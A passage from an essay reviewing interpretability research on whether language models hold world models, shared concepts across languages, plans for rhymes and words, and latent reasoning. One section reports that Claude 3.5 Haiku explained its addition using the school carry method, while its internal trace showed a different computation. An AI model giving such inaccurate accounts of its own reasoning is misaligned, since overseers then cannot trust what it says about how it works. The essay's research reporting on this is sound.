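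They also examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. In every pair, including the 94 that had failed the test, they could read the correct shared intersection from the model's states after both routes. The model therefore represented the two routes as ending in the same place. Its errors came later, usually when it had made many moves and was still far from its destination, which rarely happened in training. The signal for its position then weakened, and overlapping signals for other intersections interfered. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

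This reply to Vafa and colleagues works only for the model trained on random walks:

| Training rides | Compression score, from 0 to 1 (Vafa and colleagues) | Intersections readable with at least 90% accuracy (Beckmann and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 12.7% |
| Shortest routes with variation | 0.05 | 17.1% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99.6% |

Vafa and colleagues' probe identified the right intersection about 91% of the time, even in the model trained on shortest routes. But that figure averages over moments in rides, so a probe could reach it while doing badly at many less-visited intersections. The models trained on sensible routes seem to have had a much poorer map than the one trained on wandering. Most human writing is more like the sensible routes, because people write for a purpose and leave out many of the ways they could have put things. But a language model's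 training text describes the same things in far more ways than the taxi models' training data did.

Vafa and colleagues gave a similar test to language models. The models read clues about who was sitting in which of three seats, then judged which further clues were possible. Llama-3-70B, a text-only model, solved 98% of the puzzles when the clues fixed the seating completely. But it scored only 0.25 for compression, because when two sets of clues left the same seatings open, it often judged new clues differently after one set than after the other. GPT-4 solved every puzzle and scored 0.21 for compression. These results are evidence against independence of wording in ordinary language, though the models are now at least two years old. Vafa and colleagues also tested only the models' answers, so the models might have had the right seatings in their internal states and used them unreliably,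 as the taxi model did with its map.

### Orbits without gravity

A state can track its subject accurately and still be useful for only one task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of where planets would go next accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation. They then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force between a planet and its sun. By Newton's law, this depends on the two masses and the distance $r$ between them:

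$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The researchers gave the model five samples of solar systems and searched for the formula that best fitted its predicted forces in each. The five formulas were all different and all nonsense. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include distance. When they fitted formulas to the output of a predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities, they recovered Newton's law every time.

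The comparison may be unfair to the transformer, because a light planet follows nearly the same orbit whatever its mass, so the positions may not have contained enough information about the mass to work out the force. But the positions do show each planet's distance from its sun, and a formula that ignores distance can't be close to the right one. Vafa and colleagues compare the model to Kepler, who could predict the planets' orbits without a theory of gravity. But Kepler's laws held for every planet, whereas this model seemed to use different rules for different samples.

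The same paper reports a related problem in Othello. When the researchers trained models further to report the whole board, the models often reported boards with some squares wrong but the right set of legal moves. They seemed to group together positions that allow the same next move. Such a model would be tracking what it can write next more than the concepts its text describes. A language model might similarly give "the shop is shut" and "the shop has burned down" the same internal state because people often follow both with "so we went home".

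Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in their taxi model, but they could also tell apart nearly all the intersections within a group. A smaller version of the model learned which moves were legal before it learned to distinguish the intersections. So grouping by the next move doesn't rule out a finer representation, and may be a step towards one.

### One state for several languages

None of these studies compares a sentence with its translation. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, gave Llama-2 a few French words with their Chinese translations, then another French word to translate, such as *fleur*. To see which word the model favoured partway through its layers, they applied the matrix $W$, which normally turns only the last state into token scores, to the state after each layer $l$:

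$$p_l = \text{softmax}(W h_l)$$

In the largest model, which has 80 layers, no particular word stood out in the first 40. From about layer 41 to layer 70, the English word "flower" was more probable than its Chinese equivalent, although the prompt contained no English. The Chinese word became more probable only in the last ten layers.

One explanation is that Llama-2 translates the French into English and the English into Chinese. The content would then be independent of French and Chinese but tied to English wording, much as Sapir thought unnoticed words accompany all thinking. Wendler and colleagues think the model more likely works with concepts that lie closer to English words than to others, because about 90% of its training text was English. In the middle layers, most of each state had little effect on the token scores, so a state could contain much more than the word "flower". The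 method also compares every state with the model's vocabulary, so a concept that matched no word exactly would still look most like some word.

English words with more than one meaning could help decide between the two explanations. English uses "seal" for both the animal and a stamp in wax, while French has *phoque* for the animal and *sceau* for the stamp. A model that translated through the English word should sometimes turn *phoque* into the Chinese word for a stamp. Such mistakes would be evidence of a detour through English, but their absence would be weaker evidence against one, because later layers can still use information from the French word.

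Wendler and colleagues only read the states, so their study can't show whether one state controls the answer in several languages. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used interventions on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which they asked in different languages for the opposite of "small". According to Willison's (2025) summary, the model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. A review of the paper reports that the researchers could also change one part of the computation at a time. When they replaced the request for an opposite with one for a synonym, replaced "small" with "hot", or changed the language, the model's answer changed to match.

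This is close to the museum test, because the model can use the same concept, and the same operation on it, in more than one language. But the review mentions a threshold of about four times the activation for an intervention, and a change that large may not reflect how the model ordinarily works. Claude models also learn from images. Llama-2 learned only from text, but the evidence from it only shows what researchers can read from its activations.

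The model may well have acquired the shared state from the many web pages in two languages, where "small" and *petit* appear in matching places. That origin bears on whether the state is independent of the training text, but not on whether it is independent of wording. A Canadian child who learns the word *lait* from a bilingual milk carton doesn't end up with two concepts of milk. A sceptic who calls the state a statistical summary of translations would have a better argument if the state only linked translations, but the swaps in Claude count against that. A list of translations wouldn't let the model give the opposite of "small" in one case and a synonym in another.

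Researchers can also vary the languages a model learns from. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025) describes a series of models trained on different mixtures of languages. It reports nearly identical representations across languages, which the models turned into words of a particular language mostly in later layers. The paper calls these pivot-language representations, and its results support sharing between languages without ruling out a bias towards one of them. Training a model on several languages with no translated text would better test the sceptic's explanation.

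### From information to belief

A thermometer carries information about a room, but nobody thinks it believes the room is cold. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that an internal state should meet before researchers count it as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They argue that each of these has limits when researchers rely on it alone. Gurnee and Tegmark's study of Llama-2 shows what the conditions might involve for states about places and dates:

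| Condition | What it might require | Evidence from Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state puts most places where they are | The probe accounts for 91% of the variation in coordinates |
| Coherence | If the model puts Paris north of Lyon and Lyon north of Marseille, it doesn't write that Marseille is north of Paris | The probe can't show this, because it gives each place one latitude, and latitudes can't contradict one another |
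| Uniformity | The same direction works for lakes and cities | Leaving one kind of place out of the probe's training raises its error from 0.11 to 0.15 |
| Use | Changing the state changes what the model writes | One neuron for release dates can change the predicted decade |

By these conditions, the states in Llama-2 are more than loose correlations but not yet clearly beliefs. The largest gap is coherence, which researchers would have to test by changing a state and checking what the model then writes. If they edited the state to place Marseille north of Paris, the model should also change its answers about the weather there and the drive from Lyon. If it changed only the latitude it wrote, the state would be more like a stored coordinate than a belief about the city.

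There is stronger evidence that Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board, because changing one disc in its internal state changes which moves the model treats as legal elsewhere on the board. That state also meets most of the loose definition of thought adopted at the start, since it can fail to match the board and it affects what the model does next. Whether the state is about the board depends on disputed theories of reference, though Coelho Mollo and Millière think prediction alone might be enough for reference in cases like board games.

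A state with definite content may still not be a belief. If someone asks a model for a story in which Marseille is the capital of France, the model needs a state with that content while writing it, but this doesn't show that the model believes it. Philosophers call belief, desire and supposition propositional attitudes because each is an attitude towards something that could be true or false. A probe that detects only the content doesn't identify the attitude, which resembles what Frankfort calls force.

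In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers proposes that researchers try to recover both. He imagines a "thought logging" system that takes a description of a model's computations and relevant facts about its surroundings, and lists the model's attitudes as they change. For the story about Marseille, the log might record that the model supposes Marseille is the capital, believes Paris is, and aims to finish the story. A fuller log would also include the model's reasons and the mechanisms behind each attitude. Chalmers admits that building such a system is very difficult, and that even for people we have only limited, piecemeal logs.

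The taxi model shows what a very short log might contain. Beckmann and colleagues could read the taxi's position and the direction of its destination, the latter with a typical error of 18 degrees. When they fixed the destination's direction at north, the taxi drove north. When they removed this information, the model still made legal moves but often failed to reach distant destinations. They also found a separate direction in the model's internal states that controlled whether the taxi wandered or headed straight for the destination. So the model's tendency to head for the destination could vary while its information about where the destination was stayed the same, which is roughly how a desire to reach a place differs from a belief about where it is.

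## Intervention experiments on what a model settles before it writes

The taxi model got its destination from its prompt, whereas James's dinner guest decided for himself to warn his host about the candle, before he had any of the words. To do something similar, a language model would have to settle where a sentence was going and then choose words that led there. Many people think this is impossible because the model only predicts the next token.

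Predicting one token at a time doesn't stop a model from working out later words in advance, just as speaking one word at a time doesn't stop people from doing so. The next word can depend on a later one. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the right token is "an" if the sentence will end in "accountant" and "a" if it will end in "bookkeeper". A model that has settled on the noun will predict the article better than one that hasn't, so training on next-token prediction can teach a model to look ahead.

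### Two explanations of early computation

Training also encourages preparation more directly. Later positions read the internal states of earlier ones, so a bad prediction at the fortieth token can lead training to change how the model computes its state at the tenth. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) asked whether models learn to prepare in this way. They distinguished two reasons why an early state might help with a later token. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will help later, even if it is useless now. With breadcrumbs, what the model computes for the current token also happens to help later.

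To separate the two, Wu and colleagues trained some models "myopically". Let $\ell_j$ be the prediction error at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ the weights as the model uses them at position $i$. Ordinary training adjusts the weights using every effect of an earlier computation on a later error, while myopic training keeps only the effect on the error at the same position:

$$\text{ordinary: } \sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial \theta_i} \qquad\qquad \text{myopic: } \sum_i \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial \theta_i}$$

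A myopic model can still read its earlier states, but its training doesn't reward it for preparing them for later tokens. If it does nearly as well as an ordinary model, the features a model computes to predict the next token are enough to help it predict later ones, without separate preparation.

They first invented a task that needs pre-caching. The model reads a stream of random numbers. At some positions it only has to repeat the current number, but at others it has to apply a sine function to each of the ten previous numbers and add up the results. A small model can do this if it computes the sine of each number as it arrives and stores it for later. When 30% of positions needed the sum, the ordinary model's error was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 for always answering zero. Probes also found the stored sines in the ordinary model's states.

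Wu and colleagues got a different result with ordinary English when they trained versions of GPT-2, an early text-only model, on web text. The ordinary version had an average error of 3.28, the myopic version 3.40, and a version that couldn't read its earlier states at all 5.33. Most of the benefit of earlier states therefore came from breadcrumbs. In Pythia, a second family of text-only models, the difference between ordinary and myopic training grew with size and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters. Those models are tiny by current standards, so the result is now mainly of historical interest, though later work has found the same trend with size.

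*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) adds a third explanation for why a model computes information that is useless for predicting the next token. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a computation it learns because it helps at one position may also run at others where it doesn't help. Such information is therefore not necessarily there to help predict a later token.

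How far ahead a model prepares also seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a model's computation before its next token shared with the tokens it then produced. On sequences from a formal grammar, the shared information mostly concerned the next few tokens. In models trained to find paths, it extended much further ahead, which makes sense because the first step of a route depends on its destination.

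These explanations are about how training produced a state, while James's conditions are about what the state does once it exists. So a breadcrumb could control the rest of a sentence, and a pre-cached state could go unused.

### Rhymes chosen before the line begins

A poet writing a couplet has to end the second line with a rhyme and also make the line lead up to it. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected to find that it improvised, writing sensible words until the end of the line and only then looking for one that rhymed. They broke its internal states down into features and traced which ones had contributed to "rabbit". The trace suggested four steps:

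1. Features at "it", the end of the first line, activated features for the rhyming sound.
2. At the line break, before the second line had begun, those activated features for possible end words, including "rabbit" and "habit".
3. During the second line, the "rabbit" features promoted features that usually come before a comparison such as "like a".
4. At the end of the line, they promoted the word "rabbit".

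The trace came from a simplified copy of the model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing states in the model itself. When they suppressed "rabbit", the words in the middle of the line changed to ones that led to "habit". They also suppressed both words and added a feature for "green" from another poem. This changed the likely last word only when they did it at the line-break token.

Lindsey and colleagues then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "Boxes of books, a reader's delight", for example, it wrote "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green". The line makes sense and leads naturally to its last word, but it no longer rhymes. When "rabbit" was injected into a poem about rain, the model ended the line with "a timid hare". Lindsey and colleagues counted this as a success,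 and it suggests that the feature partly represents the animal, not only the word.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports features for a planned word in only about half of the poems examined. The model may not have planned ahead in the others, or the method may have missed the plan. The paper also says that its tracing method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts tried, and that the published examples are the successes. The couplets therefore show that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a line, but they don't establish how often it does.

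Claude 3.5 Haiku learned from images as well as text. The images probably didn't help it rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", but a better check is to look for the same ability in text-only models.

### Larger tests in other models

The first attempts found much less planning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a small text-only model, which continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Suppressing the model's features for "habit" didn't change the words before it, so there was no sign that the model had chosen those words to lead to "habit".

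Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, propose that a test of planning should require an internal state that causes the model to write a particular later word (forward planning) and also causes it to write the words that prepare for that word (backward planning). A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already have a state for "Austin" that later makes it write "Austin". But it would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so this example involves no backward planning.

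Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3, a family of instruction-tuned, text-only models, on sentences like the one about the accountant. The smallest models always wrote "a". Only the model with 14 billion parameters reliably wrote "an" where it belonged. Its states before the article contained features for "accountant", and when they set such features to zero, the model got "an" wrong more often. Multiplying the features by five helped models that had failed.

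The researchers also considered whether the results could be explained without planning. A feature for "accountant" might push up the probability of "an" just because the two words often occur together. But the feature's effect was much weaker when they blocked it from acting through other features. Alternatively, the model might treat "an accountant" as one long word. That is less plausible for "Now there is 1 dog", where the model has to work out how many dogs are left before it can choose the verb. Some smaller models could do the subtraction but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so the number they had computed didn't control their choice of verb.

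Hanna and Ameisen then asked the Qwen models to complete 985 couplets. The larger models rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme in advance, but they did almost no backward planning, meaning that they seldom chose the earlier words to suit the rhyme. When the researchers pushed the models towards a chosen word in ordinary prose, the models did some planning of both kinds, and the larger ones did more.

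Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the Qwen-3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In all three, a linear probe could predict the coming rhyme from the internal state at the line break, and it did better on larger models. They then copied internal states from one run into another to test which ones the rhyme depended on. In every model except Gemma-3-27B, copying the state at the line break had almost no effect, and the rhyme depended instead on the last word of the first line. Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break, where five attention heads accounted for about 90% of the transfer of the rhyme.

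The interventions show that most of these models improvise their rhymes, as Lindsey and colleagues had first expected of Claude, although the probe alone would have suggested that they all plan. Google trained the one exception on images as well as text, so it doesn't settle whether a model trained only on text can plan rhymes. The best evidence of backward planning in a text-only model is therefore the choice between "a" and "an", where the model plans only one word ahead. Planning in Qwen increased with size, so a larger text-only model might well plan whole lines, but that is an extrapolation.

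### States that are ready to be put into words

A rhyme is a narrow example because it commits the writer to one word. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked more generally for the internal states that a model can put into words, whether or not it does. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Their method starts from a small change to the state at some layer and position. Such a change slightly alters the final state there and at every later position, and so alters which tokens the model is likely to write. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these effects over a thousand prompts:

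$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{l,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $t$ is the position of the change and $t'$ the position of the effect. Multiplying $J_l$ by the output matrix $W$ gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. A state with a strong component in the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average across many texts, to output "spider" now or later. Averaging picks out a general tendency to output the word, rather than whatever happens to lead to it in one sentence. Wendler and colleagues' method, which applied $W$ directly to the middle layers, is the special case in which $J_l$ leaves the state unchanged.

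Typically about 25 of these directions were active at once in the middle layers, and together they made up no more than a tenth of the variation in the states. Gurnee and colleagues tested what they did by swapping two of them, as in the museum example with Monday and Tuesday:

| Task | Swap | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Think of a sport, then name it | "soccer" for "rugby" | Named rugby instead of soccer |
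| Give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs | "spider" for "ant" | 6 instead of 8 |
| Complete a couplet after "The soldier marched into the night" | "fight" for "light" | "morning light" instead of "coming fight" |

In the couplet, the swap changed both the rhyme and the word before it, which fits Hanna and Ameisen's definition of backward planning. In the spider example, by contrast, the model never writes the word "spider". Across 50 questions with a similar unwritten middle step, swapping that step led the model to give the matching answer in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

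Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether any state that carried the right information would have worked as well. They found directions for the middle steps by another method, averaging the model's states over prompts that implied the same thing in different words. They then split each direction into the part that overlapped with the sayable states and the part that didn't. Swapping the overlapping part redirected the answer on 61% of 90 questions, even though it was much smaller than the other part. Swapping the other part redirected 28%, which fell to 6% when they prevented the change from reaching the sayable states. So the model seems to do this kind of reasoning mostly through states it could also put into words.

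The model does much of its writing without using the words represented in its internal states. "Spanish" was present in those states both when the model continued a Spanish passage and when it named a famous author who wrote in the passage's language. Replacing it with "French" changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

Gurnee and colleagues compare these states to the brain's global workspace. According to global workspace theory, the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once, including speech and deliberate reasoning. They claim that the states in Claude do several of the same jobs. They don't claim that Claude has the brain's architecture, which relies on loops that a transformer's single pass through its layers lacks, and they take no position on whether Claude has experiences.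 They also say their method captures the states only approximately, because it has a direction only for concepts that match a single token.

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* contains responses that Anthropic invited from outside experts, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say that they exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the researchers, and that the report changed partly in response. Their involvement makes the work more credible, but it isn't an independent replication. *J-Space*, an explanation on the Hugging Face website, does reproduce a small example on an open model, and concludes that the findings don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

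These states fit Sellars's account of an unspoken thought as a short-lived tendency to say something. They fit James's account less well, because he held that the intention to speak contains hardly any words, and this method can describe a state only by listing words. If the model had a definite thought that no token expressed, the method would miss it or list the nearest words.

### The step into words as a loss of alternatives

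Vera (2026), in *Intention Collapse*, starts from a picture much like James's. A speaker has a rich internal state that she could express in many ways, and speaking reduces it to one of them. Vera writes this as a function from an intention $I$ and a context $C$ to a message $m$:

$$m = \kappa(I, C)$$

Many intentions can lead to the same message, so nobody can recover the exact intention from the message. Vera applies this to people and language models, and calls the step from intention to message an irreversible collapse.

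It is irreversible for a reader, who has only the words. The model loses less, because it can still read its earlier internal states. Vera's human example also conflates choosing a wording with choosing a message. He says one state could come out as "I'm exhausted" or "I barely slept". But someone can sleep badly and feel fine, so the two sentences differ in meaning, and a speaker choosing between them is still deciding what to say.

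Vera proposes three measurements and tries them on a compressed version of Mistral-7B, an instruction-tuned, text-only model. The model worked on 200 school maths problems, either answering at once or writing out its reasoning first. In a third condition, it wrote loosely related musings about numbers without solving the problem.

| Measurement | Direct answer | Written reasoning | Musings |
|---|---|---|---|
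| Correct answers | 5.5% | 53% | Not applicable |
| Uncertainty about the first token, in bits | 1.42 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| Number of main directions in which the states vary | 2.43 | 2.85 | 2.25 |
| Probe's score for predicting a correct answer (0.5 is chance) | 0.56 | 0.65 | Not measured |

The first measurement is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities just before it writes anything. An entropy of 1.42 bits is as uncertain as a choice among about 2.7 equally likely tokens, and 0.37 bits is like a choice among 1.3. Vera reads lower entropy as a more decided intention. But a model asked for only a number starts with part of the answer, whereas one asked to reason can start with a stock phrase, and it may be certain of that phrase while having no idea of the answer. A speaker may also know what she means and not care whether she begins with "The" or "This". Within each condition,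 entropy barely correlated with whether the model got a problem right, as one would expect if it measures the choice of an opening word.

Before the model wrote out its reasoning, its states contained some information about whether it would succeed, though the probe's score was modest. The 95% confidence interval for the score ran from 0.57 to 0.72, so the result probably wasn't due to chance. When the model answered directly, the interval included chance. Vera suggests that the state contains information that the answer leaves out. A simpler explanation is that the probe detected which problems were hard, perhaps from their length.

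Vera calls the results preliminary and notes that they come from one model, one set of problems and a small sample. He accepts that his measurements are coarse and may treat several things as one, and he doesn't claim that models have conscious intentions. The experiment involved no interventions, so it can't show that anything in the states controlled the words. The idea of a loss of alternatives helps describe what an intention to speak should leave open, but these measurements don't yet distinguish an intention from an opening phrase.

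### Intention, forecast or intermediate calculation

Suppose a researcher finds "rabbit" in a model's state at the start of a line. The state might be an intention to end with that word. It might instead be a forecast of how the line will end, since the model learned in pretraining to predict where other writers were going. Or it might be an intermediate calculation, like "spider" in the question about legs, which helps to produce an answer without being part of it. The three readings lead to different expectations:

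| Reading | If a researcher changes the state | If a researcher forces a word that doesn't fit it |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | The model chooses words that lead to the new ending | The model finds a way back to the ending it had settled on |
| Forecast | The words change only if the model uses the forecast to choose them | The forecast changes to suit the new word |
| Intermediate calculation | The result of the calculation changes | The model still gets the same result, whatever wording it uses |

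All three kinds of state can meet James's condition of definite content. The "spider" state may meet it best, because Gurnee and colleagues could find similar states by averaging over prompts that implied the same thing in different ways. But a person who thinks of a spider to answer "eight" does not intend to say "spider". A state can therefore have definite content, and be ready to be put into words, without being an intention to say those words.

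There is better evidence of control for the rhyme states, since changing them changed the words that led up to the rhyme. This also shows that they aren't mere forecasts like a weather forecast, since changing a weather forecast doesn't change the weather. A model's forecast of its own text can help produce that text, and a forecast used this way does much of what an intention does.

It is harder to show that a model can settle what to say while leaving the wording open. The "rabbit" state fixes one word and leaves the others free, like the plan of a comedian who knows his punchline but not how he will get to it. This is more of a plan than the early "maniac" in a slip of the tongue, which doesn't reshape the rest of the sentence, but less than the dinner guest's intention, which he could carry out without using any particular word. The line that ended in "hare" may be evidence of a plan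 less tied to one word. So may a Spanish task in which Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen's features for the coming noun stood for the English word. But the "hare" line is a single example, and the Qwen models did less well on the Spanish task.

James's last condition, the rejection of wrong words, is the most likely to separate an intention from a forecast. Gurnee and colleagues came close to testing it. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare or lower food prices, then started its reply with the option it had not preferred. Immediately after this forced choice, the word "BUT" became prominent in the model's internal states. The effect was much weaker when the forced choice was the preferred one, or before the model was trained as an assistant.

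Yet the model rarely objected. In 88% of cases it went on to argue for the option it had not preferred, and in 11% it ended its reply. When Gurnee and colleagues forced a factual error, such as the wrong capital of a country, or a choice that plainly didn't suit the person described, the model argued for the error only 3% of the time. The woman who took back "stubborn" noticed that the word was wrong and replaced it. When the forced option went against its own preference, the model seems to have registered the conflict but carried on, as the forecast reading predicts. It did correct itself on facts, but it could have done so by looking up the fact again rather than by holding to an earlier decision. Gurnee and colleagues read the conflict from the model's states but didn't change an earlier state to see whether the objection would disappear, so the experiment doesn't show what the "BUT" depended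 on.

The forced-word test from the contract example would work better on the carrot couplet. Suppose Claude has "rabbit" in its state at the line break, and a researcher forces the second line to begin "A tasty treat, a crunchy", which Gemma finished with "habit". If the state is only a forecast, the forced words should change it, and Claude should write "habit" too. If the state works as an intention, Claude should still end the line with "rabbit", perhaps by writing "snack for a rabbit". If suppressing "rabbit" at the line break then made Claude write "habit" after the same forced words, the earlier state must have been what prevented it from writing "habit" before.

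## Reasoning that a model does not write out

To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model has to work out which state that is. It can write "Dallas is in Texas" before it answers, which is a short chain of thought. It can also work out "Texas" as it processes the word "Dallas" and keep the result in its internal state at that position, for use at later positions. Or it can get from Dallas to Texas to Austin within the layers that produce a single token. Researchers call the two unwritten methods latent reasoning.

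An ordinary model can't sustain latent reasoning for long. Information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a model with 32 layers can take at most 32 reasoning steps before it must produce a token. That token then enters the first layer, and the model can build on it through another 32 layers, but the token carries far less information than the internal state that produced it.

### Steps within a single token

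Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". The model might have memorised a similar sentence, so they traced which features had contributed to the answer. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", so it must have been using the state to find the capital without writing the state out. The trace also showed a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was reasoning and relying on a simple association at the same time.

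This was one of a few hand-picked questions. The strongest evidence from 2026 is Gurnee and colleagues' experiment on a later Claude model. Swapping an unwritten step, such as the spider, redirected most of the model's answers to 50 questions.

In a medical example, Haiku read about a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and abnormal liver tests, and it suggested asking whether her vision was disturbed. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although nobody had mentioned it, and so were features for gallbladder disease. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, a symptom that would fit gallbladder disease. The model had apparently kept a second diagnosis available without writing down either one.

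To add 36 and 59, the model used two sets of features in parallel. One produced a rough total, near 92, and the other produced the last digit, 5, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

The model explained its sum using the method schools teach, but the trace showed nothing like that method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that this is because the model learned to explain sums by imitating the explanations in its training data, but learned to add through adjustments to its weights, without anyone describing the resulting method to it.

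The same features work outside arithmetic questions. To predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of *Polymer*, a journal founded in 1960, the model has to add 36 to 1959. The features for 6 and 9 were active, and when the researchers replaced them with features for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The calculation isn't tied to one wording, and the model can use it without mentioning a sum.

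### Feeding a state back in place of a word

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, let a model pass on its whole final state instead of a word. They call this method Coconut. Let $x_{t+1}$ be the vector that enters the bottom of the stack at the next position, $w_t$ the token the model has picked, $e(w_t)$ the fixed vector for that token, and $h_t$ the model's final state:

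$$\text{ordinary: } x_{t+1} = e(w_t) \qquad\qquad \text{Coconut: } x_{t+1} = h_t$$

After reading a question, the model feeds its internal state back in as input a set number of times without picking any words. Then it returns to ordinary writing and gives its answer.

Hao and colleagues first trained GPT-2 on problems with written solutions. Then they replaced the first written step with one or two latent steps, then the first two written steps, and so on until no written steps remained. They scored the model only on the remaining text, so the latent states didn't have to reproduce the missing words and could hold whatever helped with the rest.

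The researchers tried three sets of problems. GSM8k contains school maths problems, while ProntoQA and ProsQA contain logic puzzles. In ProsQA, the model has to find a path through invented rules such as "every grimpus is a rorpus", many of which don't lead to the answer.

| Method | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Answer at once | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
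| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Coconut, with a meaningless pause token in place of each state | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Coconut, without the gradual removal of written steps | 14.4% | 52.4% | 76.1% |

Written reasoning did better on the maths problems, but it used about 25 tokens per problem, compared with about 8 for Coconut. On ProsQA, Coconut did far better. Hao and colleagues think this is because one state can hold several possible next steps, while a written word commits the model to one. In one puzzle, the most likely category after the first latent step was "lempus", at 33%. If the model had written that word, it would have had to continue from there. Instead, after the second step, it gave a probability of 87% to "rorpus", which is on a different branch.

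The results with pause tokens make this explanation doubtful. Pause tokens carry no information from one step to the next, yet the model did almost as well on ProsQA with them as with the states it feeds back. Most of the improvement on that puzzle must have come from the gradual training. The fed-back states seem to matter more on the maths problems, where they raised the score from 24% to 34%. When the researchers decoded the first latent state in one of those problems, it corresponded to intermediate values in the calculation.

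Coconut also depended on written reasoning during training. Without the gradual removal of written steps, it did no better than a model that answered at once. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes another method, CODI, which trains a model's latent states to match those of a model that writes out its steps. Its experiments apply both methods to models with at most four billion parameters, so they provide little evidence of how well latent reasoning would work in a leading system.

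### Running the same layers again

A model can also reason for longer without feeding anything to the next position. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a text-only model that runs some of its layers repeatedly before it produces each token. Two layers turn the text into states $e$. A block of four layers, $R$, then combines $e$ with a working state $s$, which starts as random numbers, and produces a new working state:

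$$s_i = R(e, s_{i-1})$$

After the last repetition, two more layers turn the working state into probabilities for the next token. With 32 repetitions, the text passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model has only eight distinct layers. Geiping and colleagues varied the number of repetitions at random during training, around an average of about 32. The model has 3.5 billion parameters and learned from about 800 billion tokens, mostly web text, scientific writing and code. Unlike Coconut, it didn't need special training on written solutions to learn to use its latent steps.

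On GSM8k, after eight worked examples, the model solved 35% to 42% of problems with 32 repetitions, depending on how strict the scoring was about answer format, and none with one repetition. That comparison exaggerates the benefit of repetition, because the model rarely ran so few repetitions in training. A fairer comparison is with a matched model that ran the block only once throughout training. After each had trained on 180 billion tokens, the repeating model solved 9% to 10% of the problems and the matched model about 2%. The gap was proportionally much smaller on science questions that mostly require recall, where the repeating model scored 81% and the matched model 73%.

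So repeated latent computation helps with problems that take several steps. This doesn't show that each repetition is a step of reasoning, since a conventional model with more layers might have improved too. The worked examples also encouraged the model to write out its reasoning. Without them it scored between 25% and 38%, so written steps still seemed to help, even though the model ran 132 layers of computation for every word. OLMo-2, a conventional model with twice as many parameters and five times as much training text, solved 62% to 66%.

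*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes a newer repeating design that learns only from whether its final output is right. It isn't given written steps to imitate, and more repetitions don't make the text longer. If such designs come to match written reasoning on hard problems, much of what models now write before answering will become unnecessary.

### Written reasoning as inner speech

For now, writing out their reasoning helps models a great deal, much as talking to themselves helps people. The philosopher Buckner compares the two in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*. He doubts that a language model could be a whole mind, but thinks it could serve as the inner speech of a larger system that also has perception, memory and goals.

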